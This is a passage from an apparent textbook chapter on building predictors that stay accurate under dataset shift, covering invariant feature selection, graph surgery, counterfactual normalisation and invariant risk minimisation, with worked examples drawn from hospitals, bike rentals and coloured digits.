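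For example, suppose θ is 1 in one source environment and 1.2 in the other, and X1 has variance 1 in both. With X1 and X2 as features, the residual variance is 0.50 in the first environment and 0.41 in the second. A test comparing these variances at the 5% level would detect the difference about one time in ten with 50 cases per environment, and nearly nine times in ten with 1,000.

A larger sample does not help if θ never changes in the source data. Suppose θ = 1 in both environments, and X1 has variance 1 in one and 4 in the other. Then {X1, X2} correctly passes as a stable set for these two environments. Its expected squared error is 0.5, so the method selects it over {X1}. If X1 has variance 1 at a third hospital where θ = −1, the selected model has an error of 3.5, compared with 1 for a model using X1 alone and 2 for predicting the mean. ICP would have returned only X1 from the same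 source data, because {X1} also passes.

In simulations by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, the search usually excluded features whose mechanisms had changed between the source environments, but it kept many whose mechanisms could have changed but had not. A developer can make the search stricter by raising the p-value that a set of features must exceed to pass, although the search then rejects more sets that are stable. No set passes if the threshold is high enough, while a threshold of zero lets every set pass and reduces the method to ordinary pooled regression.

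### Averaging over several stable sets

Often several subsets pass the test and predict about equally well, so the choice between them depends on chance. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, propose averaging the subsets' predictions. Their method, stabilised regression, scores each subset for stability and for accuracy. It then fits a regression to each subset that exceeds a cut-off on both scores, and averages these regressions with equal weights. A subset counts as stable if the mean of Y given its features is the same in every environment, which is a weaker requirement than having the same conditional distribution of Y.

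Pfister and colleagues also describe the set that such a search should find if the graph were known. Without shifts, the best features are the direct causes of Y, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. These form the Markov blanket of Y, and once a model has them, no other feature adds information. They define the stable blanket by removing every direct effect of Y whose own mechanism changes, along with everything downstream of it, and then taking the smallest set that contains all the information about Y in the remaining features. In the small model with X3, the Markov blanket is {X1, X2, X3} and the stable blanket is {X1, X3}. They prove that if the mechanism of Y does not change and there are no hidden confounders, no other set whose relation to the mean of Y is constant has a lower expected squared error.

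Ordinary regression can approach the same answer if the source environments differ strongly enough. In another version of the small model, X2 = Y + c + noise, where c is constant within each environment but differs between them. If c has variance V across the source environments, pooled regression gives X1 the coefficient (1 + V)/(2 + V) and X2 the coefficient 1/(2 + V). Both coefficients are 0.5 when V = 0, but they are 0.9 and 0.1 when V = 8. A special method is therefore most useful when the shifts in the training data are milder than those expected later. Anchor regression also addresses this situation.

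Pfister and colleagues applied their method to 315 measurements of 3,939 proteins in the livers of mice on high-fat or low-fat diets. Their target was a protein that helps make cholesterol. Many of the proteins the method selected with confidence belonged to the same biological pathway as the target or a neighbouring one. The analysis also separated proteins whose relation to the target was the same on both diets from those whose relation changed. A developer could use such a list of unstable features to decide which measuring practices to investigate.

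### Using unlabelled data from the target environment

Hospitals often have plenty of patient records before they know the outcomes. In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) use unlabelled data of this kind from the target environment to check the assumption that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues have to make about it. They look for a set of features A that separates Y from the difference between source and target, so that P(Y | A) is the same in both. They cannot test this directly because Y is missing in the target data, so they try to deduce it from relations they can test.

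Suppose the source data span several years, and the graph is X1 → Y → X2, although the developer does not know this. The data show three things:

- The year is associated with Y.
- Among cases with the same X1, the year is not associated with Y.
- Among cases with the same Y, the year is not associated with X2.

The first two findings imply that the year affects Y only through X1, and that X1 and Y have no hidden confounder. A confounder would have created an open path from the year to Y when X1 was held fixed. The third finding implies that X2 is not a cause of Y. If it were, Y would be a collider, and holding Y fixed would have linked the year to X2. If moving to the new hospital does not directly change Y, it can affect Y only through X1, so {X1} is a separating set.

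An automatic theorem prover does this reasoning. The developer ranks the subsets by their error in the source data, and the program goes down the list until it proves that one separates Y from the move. If it finds none, it makes no prediction. The proof assumes that the features do not influence which environment a case belongs to, that the move does not directly affect Y, and that any independence involving Y in the source data also holds in the target. It also assumes that no independence arises by coincidence, as when two causal effects exactly cancel out.

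Magliacane and colleagues divide the error of a model that uses the features A into two parts:

total bias = transfer bias + incomplete information bias.

Transfer bias is the difference between the best predictions from A in the target and in the source. Incomplete information bias comes from leaving out features that would help in the target. In the small model, suppose X1 has variance 1 and θ is 1 in the source and −1 in the target. A model with both features has a transfer bias of −X2, whose mean square is 3, and no incomplete information bias. A model with X1 alone has no transfer bias, and its incomplete information bias has a mean square of 0.5. If θ were 1 in both environments, the model with both features would have neither bias and would be the better choice.

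They tested the method on 200 simulated systems of three variables, and it made a prediction in 121. It had lower errors than standard feature selection when the shifts were large, but seemed to do worse when source and target were very similar. They also built 1,000 small prediction problems from blood measurements of 441 ordinary mice and about ten mutant mice for each of 13 deleted genes. The method abstained in 170 of these and did about as well as standard selection in the rest. The independence tests had little data because there were so few mutant mice. The program could handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

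### The cost of the search

A full search over p features tests 2^p subsets. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues needed 1.57 seconds for ten features, or about 1.5 milliseconds per subset. The pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used have 46 variables, and at that speed a full search would take more than 3,000 years.

A developer can shorten the search in several ways. ICP can stop as soon as the empty set passes, because the intersection must then be empty. A developer who assumes that Y has at most three direct causes needs to test only 16,262 subsets of the 46 variables, which would take less than half a minute. A developer can also shortlist features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and search only among those. Peters and colleagues show that ICP's guarantee then weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, provided the shortlist contains all the causes with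 probability at least 1 − α. A greedy search, which adds or removes one feature at a time, took Rojas-Carulla and colleagues 1.21 seconds for 30 features, but it may miss the best stable set.

No algorithm is likely to find a stable set of features quickly in every case. Gu and colleagues consider linear models in two environments and assume that the developer knows all the variances and covariances exactly. They prove that even deciding whether any set of features has the same nonzero coefficients in both environments is NP-hard. Their proof translates into this question a standard logic problem, in which one must decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. A fast method that always found a stable set would therefore also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

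The difficulty remains even when the data identify a single best answer, each feature is correlated with only a few others, and unstable sets differ greatly between environments. It also affects prediction. Gu and colleagues show that no fast method can guarantee even a reasonable error for the stable predictor in every case, unless all NP-hard problems of this kind have fast solutions. In ordinary regression with many features, by contrast, the lasso predicts well without finding exactly the right subset. Gu and colleagues' result concerns the hardest cases, and real datasets may be much easier.

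Gu and colleagues also propose a compromise that avoids testing every subset. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

average squared error across environments + γ Σ_j w_k(j) |β_j|.

The weight w_k(j) is larger for features whose inclusion makes predictions vary more between environments, and k controls how much computation goes into the weights. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary pooled regression, and as γ grows, the coefficients of unstable features shrink towards zero. A small k is enough to recover the stable solution if the features have a simple enough structure, but the developer usually can't verify that they do.

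### Selection methods from 2026

Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, replace the search with random sampling. They represent a choice of features as a list of weights between 0 and 1. To learn what plausible choices look like, they train a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, on selections made by simpler methods such as the lasso and decision trees. The sampler then moves towards choices with a low value of

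U = mean loss across environments + λ × variance of the loss across environments.

The method developed by Malarkkan and colleagues runs several times from different starting points, which shows how much the selected features vary. It uses scores based on ICP to favour features that appear stable. On public datasets for classification and regression, they report more consistent selections and better accuracy under shift than with methods based on sparsity, decision trees or repeated subsampling.

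A weakness of U is that it compares the losses of predictors trained separately in each environment, and these can be equal even when the relation between the features and the target differs. Suppose the small model has θ = 1 in one environment and θ = −1 in the other, with the same variance of X1 in both. Predictors that use X1 and X2 have a squared error of 0.5 in each environment, so the variance of the loss is zero, although the coefficient of X2 has changed sign. With X1 alone, the error is 1 in each. The unstable set therefore does better on U, and avoiding that set depends on the scores from ICP.

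*MOTIF*, by Jang, Yun and colleagues (2026), addresses data that have no obvious division into environments. They predict the bandgap, an electronic property, of two-dimensional perovskites, which are layered crystals with organic molecules between the layers. A large language model sorts these molecules in nine ways, for example by size, polarity or flexibility, and each way divides the training data into two to four groups. Within each division, a Chow test checks whether the linear relation between a feature and the bandgap is the same in every group. A feature passes if its p-value is above 0.01, a more lenient threshold than the usual 0.05. The method then fits models using the features that passed, keeps only the divisions that improve predictions for left-out groups of training data, and takes the median of the resulting predictions.

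Jang and colleagues tested this on 753 compounds from six chemical families, holding out one family at a time. The mean absolute error was 0.111 electronvolts (eV), compared with 0.122 eV for the same type of model without the selection step. The selection step reduced the error for four families, most of all for ring-shaped cycloalkyl molecules (from 0.137 to 0.098 eV), and increased it for the other two. In a stricter test, they chose the settings using two families and evaluated the model on the other four, and the error fell from 0.123 to 0.117 eV. Both improvements are modest. The language model was far more useful for sorting molecules than for predicting bandgaps itself, where its best mean error was 0.461 eV.

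Testing one feature at a time saves much computation, but it can mislead because stability is a property of sets of features. In the small model with X3, the slope of Y on X3 alone is 0.67 when X1 has variance 1 and 0.83 when X1 has variance 4. A Chow test on single features would probably discard X3, even though {X1, X3} is the best stable set. In the example from Gu and colleagues where the slopes on X2 coincide, the same test would tend to keep X1 and X2, even though they are unstable together.

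All these methods fail when the mechanism of Y itself changes, because no set of features is then stable. For classification, Goddard and Xiang (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*. They look for features such that

P_e(Y = y | X = x) = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x)),

where the function ρ_y is the same in every environment and ψ_e may change. The developer learns ρ_y from labelled source data and estimates ψ_e in the target environment from unlabelled features.

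For example, let Y be whether a patient has an infection, X1 the patient's age, and X2 an antibody reading. An outbreak changes the risk of infection at each age, but the average reading for a given age and infection status stays the same. Write g₁(x) for the average reading among infected patients of age x, and g₀(x) for the average among uninfected ones. The average among all patients of that age is a mixture of the two, so

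P(Y = 1 | X1 = x) = (E[X2 | X1 = x] − g₀(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₀(x)).

Suppose that infected 60-year-olds average 10 and uninfected ones average 4. If 60-year-olds at the original hospital average 5.2 overall, then 20% of them are infected. If those at a new hospital average 7, then 50% are infected. The developer can calculate this without any diagnoses from the new hospital.

The method requires g₁ and g₀ to differ, and with three classes instead of two it requires two features like X2. It also needs enough unlabelled patients to estimate the new averages before it can make predictions. Goddard and Xiang tested it on simulated data and on measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which researchers can alter the light sources and sensors to create known shifts. The method consistently outperformed the standard classifiers and the methods based on full stability that they compared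 it with.

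## Building a stable predictor when no set of features is stable

Choosing features helps only if some useful set of them is stable. When the only stable set is the empty one, a developer can build a predictor from the parts of the data-generating process that stay the same everywhere. Subbaswamy and colleagues introduce this method, which they call graph surgery, in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, using the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer.

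### Aspirin, smoking and lung cancer

The model predicts lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and from whether the patient takes aspirin (A). Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (K) raises the risk of both cancer and heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, but nobody recorded who smokes. Prescribing varies between hospitals, so a selection node S, which marks a mechanism that may change, points to aspirin. Two paths connect it to cancer:

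S → A ← K → T

S → A → C ← T

The upper path opens when the model uses aspirin, where the arrows converge, or chest pain, which is downstream of aspirin. The lower path opens when the model uses chest pain without aspirin. So {A}, {C} and {A, C} are all unstable. The empty set is stable, but a model without features predicts the overall rate of cancer for every patient.

Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer, and smokers make up 75% of those with cancer and 25% of those without. The source hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and to nobody else, so 60% of patients with cancer take it, compared with 20% of the others. Among patients on aspirin, 40% of those with cancer have chest pain, as do 10% of those without. For a patient with pain who takes aspirin, an ordinary model of both features learns that

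P(T=1 | C=1, A=1) = (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.57.

The factors 0.6 and 0.2 depend on the source hospital's prescribing policy. Aspirin counts as evidence of cancer only because it reveals who smokes.

### Removing the prescribing policy

The joint distribution is a product of four mechanisms:

P(K, T, A, C) = P(K) P(T | K) P(A | K) P(C | T, A)

Only P(A | K) differs between hospitals. Graph surgery deletes this factor and sets A to the value observed for the patient. Summing over K then leaves

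P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) P(C | T, A).

The notation do(A) means that something outside the system sets A, in place of its usual mechanism. In the graph, this removes every arrow into A, including the one from S. The intervention is imaginary, and it gives each patient the treatment that the patient already has. A developer can estimate both remaining factors from the source data, and for the same patient they give

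(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.31.

This prediction still uses aspirin because aspirin changes how much pain a patient with or without cancer would feel, but it no longer uses aspirin as a sign of smoking.

| Prescribing policy | Correct probability | Ordinary model | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin for 80% of smokers only (source) | 57% | 57% | 31% |
| Aspirin regardless of smoking | 31% | 57% | 31% |
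| Aspirin for 80% of non-smokers only | 13% | 57% | 31% |

The surgery prediction is the same at every hospital, but it is correct only where prescribing does not depend on smoking. The correct probability for this patient ranges from 13% to 57% across all possible prescribing policies. A stable predictor avoids the largest errors, but it is wrong at the source hospital, where the ordinary model is exactly right.

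The chest X-ray example has the same structure. When nobody recorded the department, the only stable feature set was the empty one, but graph surgery can still build a stable predictor from P(pneumonia) P(image | pneumonia, style). This requires modelling how images look for each combination of disease and style, which is much harder than building a classifier.

### Whether the source data determine the answer

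P(T | C, do(A)) describes a hypothetical situation, and the source data may not be enough to calculate it when there are hidden confounders. An interventional distribution is identifiable if every model that has the same graph and produces the same data gives it the same value.

Suppose X and Y are equal in every record, and both are 1 in half the records. If X determines Y, setting X to 1 for everyone would make Y equal 1 for everyone. If a hidden confounder determines both, Y would still be 1 for only half. When the graph allows both X → Y and a hidden confounder, P(Y | do(X)) is therefore not identifiable, and more data of the same kind will not help.

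In other graphs, a hidden confounder does no harm. Suppose doctors choose a dose M, which affects recovery Y only through the measured drug level Z. Unrecorded severity affects both the dose and recovery, and dosing policies differ:

S → M → Z → Y, with M ← severity → Y

No set of features is stable here, not even the empty one. Using the dose or the drug level opens the path S → M ← severity → Y, and using neither leaves S → M → Z → Y open. Yet the interventional distribution is identifiable:

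P(Y | Z, do(M)) = Σ_m P(Y | M = m, Z) P(M = m)

For a patient with a given drug level, the developer averages the predictions for that level over the source hospital's mix of doses. Averaging breaks the link between dose and severity, but it requires source data in which each drug level occurs at each dose. Causal inference researchers call this pattern of causes the front-door graph.

### The algorithm

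The graph surgery algorithm takes a selection diagram and searches for the best stable predictor:

1. Find the mutable variables M. If a selection node points to an unrecorded variable, treat the recorded variables that this variable affects as mutable.
2. For every subset Z of the other features, consider P(Y | Z, do(M)).
3. Run an existing procedure called the ID algorithm. It either gives a formula for this distribution in terms of the source data or reports that the distribution is not identifiable.
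4. Repeat the check with the target also set by intervention, which sometimes produces a usable formula when step 3 does not.
5. Fit a model for each factor in each formula, rescale the result so that the probabilities of the possible values of Y sum to one, and measure its loss on held-out source data.
6. Return the predictor with the lowest loss, or report failure if no distribution was identifiable.

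Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, so any predictor it returns is stable. Intervening on the mutable variables cuts every arrow from a selection node, so nothing marked as changeable can affect the result. They also prove that the algorithm is complete, so if it fails, no stable predictor of this kind exists. Both theorems assume that the graph is correct. Any stable set of features also corresponds to some interventional distribution, so surgery works wherever feature selection does, and in some cases where it doesn't. Like feature selection, the algorithm has to search many subsets of features, and each may require fitting several models.

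Step 4 also covers the case where the mechanism of the target changes, which makes every set of features unstable. In the aspirin example, if the mechanism of cancer varies instead of the prescribing policy, the algorithm drops P(T) and uses only P(C | T, A). For the patient with pain and aspirin, this gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%, as if half of all patients had cancer. This number is stable, but it is far too high to be the probability of cancer where 10% of patients have it. The ratio 0.4 / 0.1 carries over to other hospitals. It measures how strongly the pain supports a diagnosis of cancer, and a hospital would have to combine it with a local estimate of risk to get a probability.

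### Simulations and bike rentals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested surgery on simulated data from a linear version of the aspirin graph. They compared it with ordinary regression and with the stable-subset method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, giving those two methods data from ten environments and surgery data from only one. When the prescribing policy changed, surgery's error stayed constant and ordinary regression's grew rapidly. Close to the training environments, though, ordinary regression was the most accurate. Only the empty set of features was stable, but the stable-subset method kept all the features in 70% of 500 repetitions.

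In a second simulation, the effect of smoking on cancer changed instead. Surgery's error was again nearly constant, and the stable-subset method kept all the features in 60% of runs. These tests were severe. In the first simulation, the prescribing coefficients for the training environments were drawn from a standard normal distribution, so they rarely exceeded 2 in size, while those for the test environments were as large as 100.

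The real data were two years of hourly bike rentals, which the models predicted from temperature, "feeling" temperature, humidity and wind speed. Subbaswamy and colleagues trained the models on three seasons and tested them on the fourth. They did not know the true graph, so they proposed one in which unrecorded factors linked to the time of year are confounders, and the mechanisms of temperature, humidity and wind are mutable. No set of features is stable under this graph. They also tested anchor regression, which protects against shifts up to a size the developer chooses. The table gives the mean squared error for the square root of the number of rentals.

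| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Stable subset | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | **20.5** | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | **23.2** | **23.2** | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | **29.9** |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | **28.2** |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | **32.2** | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | **39.2** | 46.1 | 39.5 |
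| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | **44.4** |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests and the highest in two. Its average error was 34.7, compared with 33.9 for ordinary regression and 33.5 for anchor regression. Its highest error, 54.8, was also the highest of any method, even though surgery is meant to limit error in bad cases. Either the proposed graph is wrong or the seasons differ too little for a stable predictor to do better, and we can't tell which from the errors alone.

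### When surgery does not minimise the worst-case risk

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, for squared error, surgery has the lowest worst-case risk of any predictor if the formula that uses all the non-mutable features reduces to P(Y | W) for some set of features W. But W is then a stable set, so feature selection could have found the same predictor.

They state the same result for formulas that do not depend on the mutable variables, such as the one for drug levels, but this condition is not enough to guarantee it. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, and nobody recorded which type each patient is. At a low drug level, the types' outcomes are 2, −1 and −1; at a high level, they are −1, 2 and −1. The average is 0 at both levels, so surgery always predicts 0. At a hospital that gives nearly all patients of the first type a low level and nearly all of the second type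 a high one, its mean squared error is about (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3. A model that predicted 0.5 for everyone would be wrong by 1.5 each time, so its mean squared error would be 2.25 at every hospital.

The aspirin formula meets neither condition. For formulas like it, using more stable information can even raise the worst-case risk. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a graph of three variables. The graph could describe a disease that affects both the type of test a doctor orders and the result. The choice of test is mutable, while the accuracy of each test is fixed.

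Suppose 10% of patients have the disease. The good test is positive for 90% of them and for 10% of healthy patients, and the cheap test gives no information. The surgery model predicts a 50% chance of disease after a positive result on the good test, 1% after a negative one, and 10% after the cheap test. The worst hospital for this model gives every healthy patient the good test and every sick patient the cheap one. Its mean squared error there is 0.104, while predicting 10% for everyone would give an error of 0.090 at any hospital.

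Such a hospital is unrealistic, but a related weakness appeared in real data. The surgery algorithm chooses between stable predictors by their loss on source data, which may be a poor guide to their worst-case risk. Liu and colleagues instead train a neural network to set the mutable variables to maximise each predictor's loss, then choose the predictor with the lowest maximum loss. Their method assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that the target's mechanism does not change.

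Liu and colleagues tried their method on 757 records from a study of Alzheimer's disease, predicting a score for daily functioning from brain scans, genetic data and demographic data. They divided the records into seven age groups, trained on four and tested on the other three. The largest mean squared error in a test group was 0.89 for their method, 1.07 for surgery, which came second of ten methods, and 1.40 for an ordinary model. Among the stable predictors, those with a lower loss on the validation data tended to have a higher worst-case error. They reduced the search from 2²⁵ subsets to 25,307 groups of equivalent subsets, so it took 42 hours instead of an estimated 6.4 years.

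### Subtracting a known effect

*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018), published a year before graph surgery, proposed adjusting an unstable feature so that a model can still use it. Its example is a model that screens for meningitis, which can make blood pressure drop dangerously. Beta blockers also lower blood pressure. Smoking, which nobody recorded, raises the risk of meningitis. It also leads to heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. As with aspirin, prescribing varies, so neither the drug nor the blood pressure is a stable feature.

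The solution is to estimate what each patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug. If beta blockers lower it by 15 points, a patient on the drug with a reading of 95 has an adjusted value of 110, while an untreated patient with the same reading stays at 95 and is more likely to have meningitis. The developer finds the size of the effect by fitting an equation for blood pressure to source patients, whose diagnoses are known. The developer then needs only a new patient's prescriptions to adjust their reading.

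The algorithm first removes every feature that has an open unstable path to the target. It then checks whether each removed feature can be adjusted. If all of a feature's unstable paths begin with recorded causes of that feature, the algorithm subtracts the effects of those causes and includes the adjusted feature in the model. The subtraction assumes that the effects are additive. If beta blockers lowered blood pressure more in patients with meningitis, a single correction would be wrong for some patients.

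In a simulated transfer between two hospitals, an ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.80, while the adjusted model's rose from 0.96 to 0.97. Subbaswamy and Saria then added random errors to the adjusted values. When these errors were large, the adjusted model did worse at the second hospital than a model that kept the unstable features.

They also used hospital records of 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that affects the blood. The main feature was a measure of blood clotting, from which they subtracted the effects of treatments, chronic conditions and age. To create a shift, they discarded 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects false alarms better than AUC when a disease is rare. The ordinary model's score fell from 0.45 on similarly biased data to 0.24 on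 unbiased data, while the adjusted model's score fell only from 0.38 to 0.30.

### Three levels of stable distribution

*A Universal Hierarchy* (Subbaswamy et al.) arranges these methods in three levels by how precisely they can remove unstable arrows from the graph.

| Level | Predicts from | What it removes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | P(Y \| Z) | Whole paths, by choosing which features to use | A stable set of features |
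| Intervening | P(Y \| Z, do(M)) | Every arrow into the mutable variables | An identifiable formula and a fitted model for each factor |
| Counterfactuals | Recorded features and adjusted ones | Individual arrows | Identifiability and assumptions about the form of the equations |

Each level includes all the stable distributions of the levels above it in the table. An interventional or counterfactual predictor may still be stable when no set of features is. If no counterfactual predictor is stable, no predictor at the other levels is stable either.

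The extra precision of counterfactuals is not always usable. Suppose the target Y affects a feature Z with a strength that varies between hospitals, and a hidden confounder also links them. Intervening on Z removes both connections, while the counterfactual value of Z with Y set to zero would keep the information from the confounder. But calculating that value for a new patient requires knowing both the strength of the effect at the new hospital and Y itself, which the model is supposed to predict. In simpler cases, interventions and counterfactuals can give identical predictions. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) gives a linear example in which intervening on one feature is the same as subtracting its effect from another.

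### Learning part of the graph from data

I-SPEC is mainly meant for using surgery when developers cannot draw the whole graph. It pools data from several environments, adds the environment as a variable, and runs an algorithm that infers arrows from conditional independences. This produces a partial graph, which leaves open whatever the data cannot determine. Developers then choose the mutable variables, guided by a list of variables that seem to depend directly on the environment. The method accepts an interventional distribution only if the same formula for it is valid in every graph that fits the data.

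Subbaswamy and Saria applied it to predicting deaths among 24,787 intensive care patients at three hospitals. To guarantee a harmful shift, they added a simulated feature, the time of day of laboratory tests. Morning tests were associated with higher mortality at hospital 1 and night tests at hospital 3, while test time and mortality were unrelated at hospital 2. The partial graph included 12 features that might have shifted. They protected one model against changes in all 12, and another only against changes in test time and type of admission, which they considered matters of hospital policy. The table gives the median AUC of logistic regression models trained at hospital 1.

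| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no protection | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protected against all 12 possible shifts | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Protected against two chosen shifts | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Protecting against every shift worked worse than protecting against none, even at hospital 3, where the relation with test times had reversed. Protecting against two shifts improved performance by 0.01 and 0.02 at the other two hospitals but reduced it by 0.05 at the first. These gains may be overestimated, because Subbaswamy and Saria learned the graph from all three hospitals, including the two used for testing.

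They left physiological features such as bicarbonate unprotected because changes there might reflect real differences in treatment, and predictions should respond to those. But a fixed model cannot respond to a change that was absent from its training data, so leaving a feature unprotected means accepting the risk that its mechanism will change.

### Bounding the error when no formula exists

If no useful interventional distribution is identifiable, a developer may still be able to limit the error in the target environment. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, calculate the highest error a given predictor could have there, across all models that fit both the selection diagram and the source data.

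With two binary variables, a graph X → Y and a hidden confounder, this is a small optimisation problem. Each person's Y follows one of four rules: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. With two possible values of X, that makes eight types of person, and the source data restrict how common each type can be. The method searches the mixes of types that fit the data for the one where the predictor does worst. In the earlier example where X and Y were always equal, half the people could be "always 0" and half "always 1". A new environment could then flip everyone's X, so a model that predicts Y = X could be wrong every time.

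Other graphs give useful bounds. In a simulated example by Jalaldoust and colleagues, the label Y has ten direct causes and is also related to two further features, W and Z. The mechanisms that generate W and the causes vary between environments. A classifier that used the causes and W had error rates of 1% and 4% in the source environments and 49% in the target environment. One that used only the direct causes was wrong 20% of the time everywhere. The best choice was to predict that Y equals Z, which was wrong 3% to 5% of the time. P(Y | Z) is not stable, because W affects Z. But Z is a copy of Y 90% of the time and a copy of W otherwise. This mechanism does not change, so the error cannot exceed 10%, whatever happens to W.

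## Learning stable features from images, text and other raw data

All the methods so far start from features that someone has already defined, such as age or blood pressure. In images, the same pixel may show part of a cow in one photograph and grass in the next, so selecting pixels cannot separate the animal from its surroundings. Text has the same problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. With such data, a developer has to construct the features as well as choose among them.

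*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an image as generated by two sets of factors. Core factors, such as an animal's shape, determine the label, while non-core factors, such as the background or pose, affect only the image. The way these factors produce the image and label is the same in every environment, but the association between core and non-core factors changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model predicts as well as possible in a target environment if its output does not depend on the non-core factors, its expected loss in the source environment is as low as possible, and the source contains every core factor that occurs in the target. Developers cannot check the first condition directly because the data do not record the factors.

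### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, extended the idea behind invariant causal prediction (ICP) to learned features. Their method, IRM, trains a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which predicts the target from those features:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimise R_e(w′ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w′ in every source environment e.

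R_e is the expected loss in environment e. The constraint requires one classifier to be the best for these features in every source environment. For common losses, this holds when E[Y | Φ(X)] is the same in all of them. With a yes/no target, P(Y | Φ(X)) is then also the same across these environments. The requirement is weaker than a stable P(Y | Φ(X)) when the target is numerical, because the noise in Y may still vary.

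The constraint puts one optimisation problem inside another, which is hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

If multiplying every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope in that environment is not zero and the penalty is positive. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training on the pooled data, called empirical risk minimisation.

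In environment A of the small model (θ = 1, X1 has variance 1), 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 is the best predictor, so its penalty is zero. In environment B (θ = 2, X1 has variance 4), its predictions are too large, and multiplying them by 0.68 would minimise the error, so its penalty is positive. Using X1 alone as the predictor gives no penalty in either environment.

### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 another, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They coloured each image red or green according to its final label, but used the wrong colour for 20% of images in one source environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the target. The digit's shape therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy in all three environments. Colour predicts it with 80% and 90% accuracy in the source environments,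 but only 10% in the target.

Adding each pixel's red and green values together removes the colour and produces a greyscale image. Selecting pixels can't do this, because every inked pixel carries both shape and colour. The experiment tests whether IRM can learn an equivalent transformation without being told about colour.

| Model | Accuracy in source environments | Accuracy in target |
|---|---|---|
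| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible stable model | 75% | 75% |

IRM came close to the greyscale model. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the target environment, which a developer could not do before deployment.

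### How many environments IRM needs

In the small model, the predictor −0.44·X1 + 0.62·X2 also has a slope of zero in both A and B, so like X1 it incurs no penalty. Its expected squared errors in A and B are 1.21 and 0.61, which add up to less than the 2 for X1, so IRM with linear features would choose it. At a hospital where θ = −1 and X1 has variance 1, its error would be 7.2, compared with 3.2 for ordinary regression on the pooled data and 1 for X1. Given enough data, ICP would reject this predictor because its residual variance differs between A and B. IRM does not penalise that difference, since it allows the noise in Y to vary. A third environment with another value of θ would normally rule the predictor out.

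Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments are enough in a model of classification. Each label is +1 or −1, and each feature is normally distributed around a mean that has opposite signs for the two labels. The means of the stable features are the same in every environment, while those of the d unstable features vary between environments. The developer sees only a linear mixture of all the features, but has unlimited data from E source environments.

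- If E > d, then under mild conditions IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the stable features.
- If E ≤ d and the environments' means are linearly independent, some predictor uses unstable features, satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss. IRM therefore prefers it.

Two unstable features and two hospitals are enough to show the second case. Suppose the first feature has mean 2 for sick patients and −2 for healthy ones at hospital 1, but carries no information at hospital 2. The second feature does the reverse. If both have variance 1, their sum has the same distribution for sick patients at both hospitals, and likewise for healthy ones, so it looks like a stable feature. At a third hospital where the first feature has changed sign and the second is uninformative, the sum would point the wrong way. Images may have hundreds of unstable dimensions, and few developers have data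 from hundreds of hospitals. (The small model has a numerical target, so this threshold does not apply to it.)

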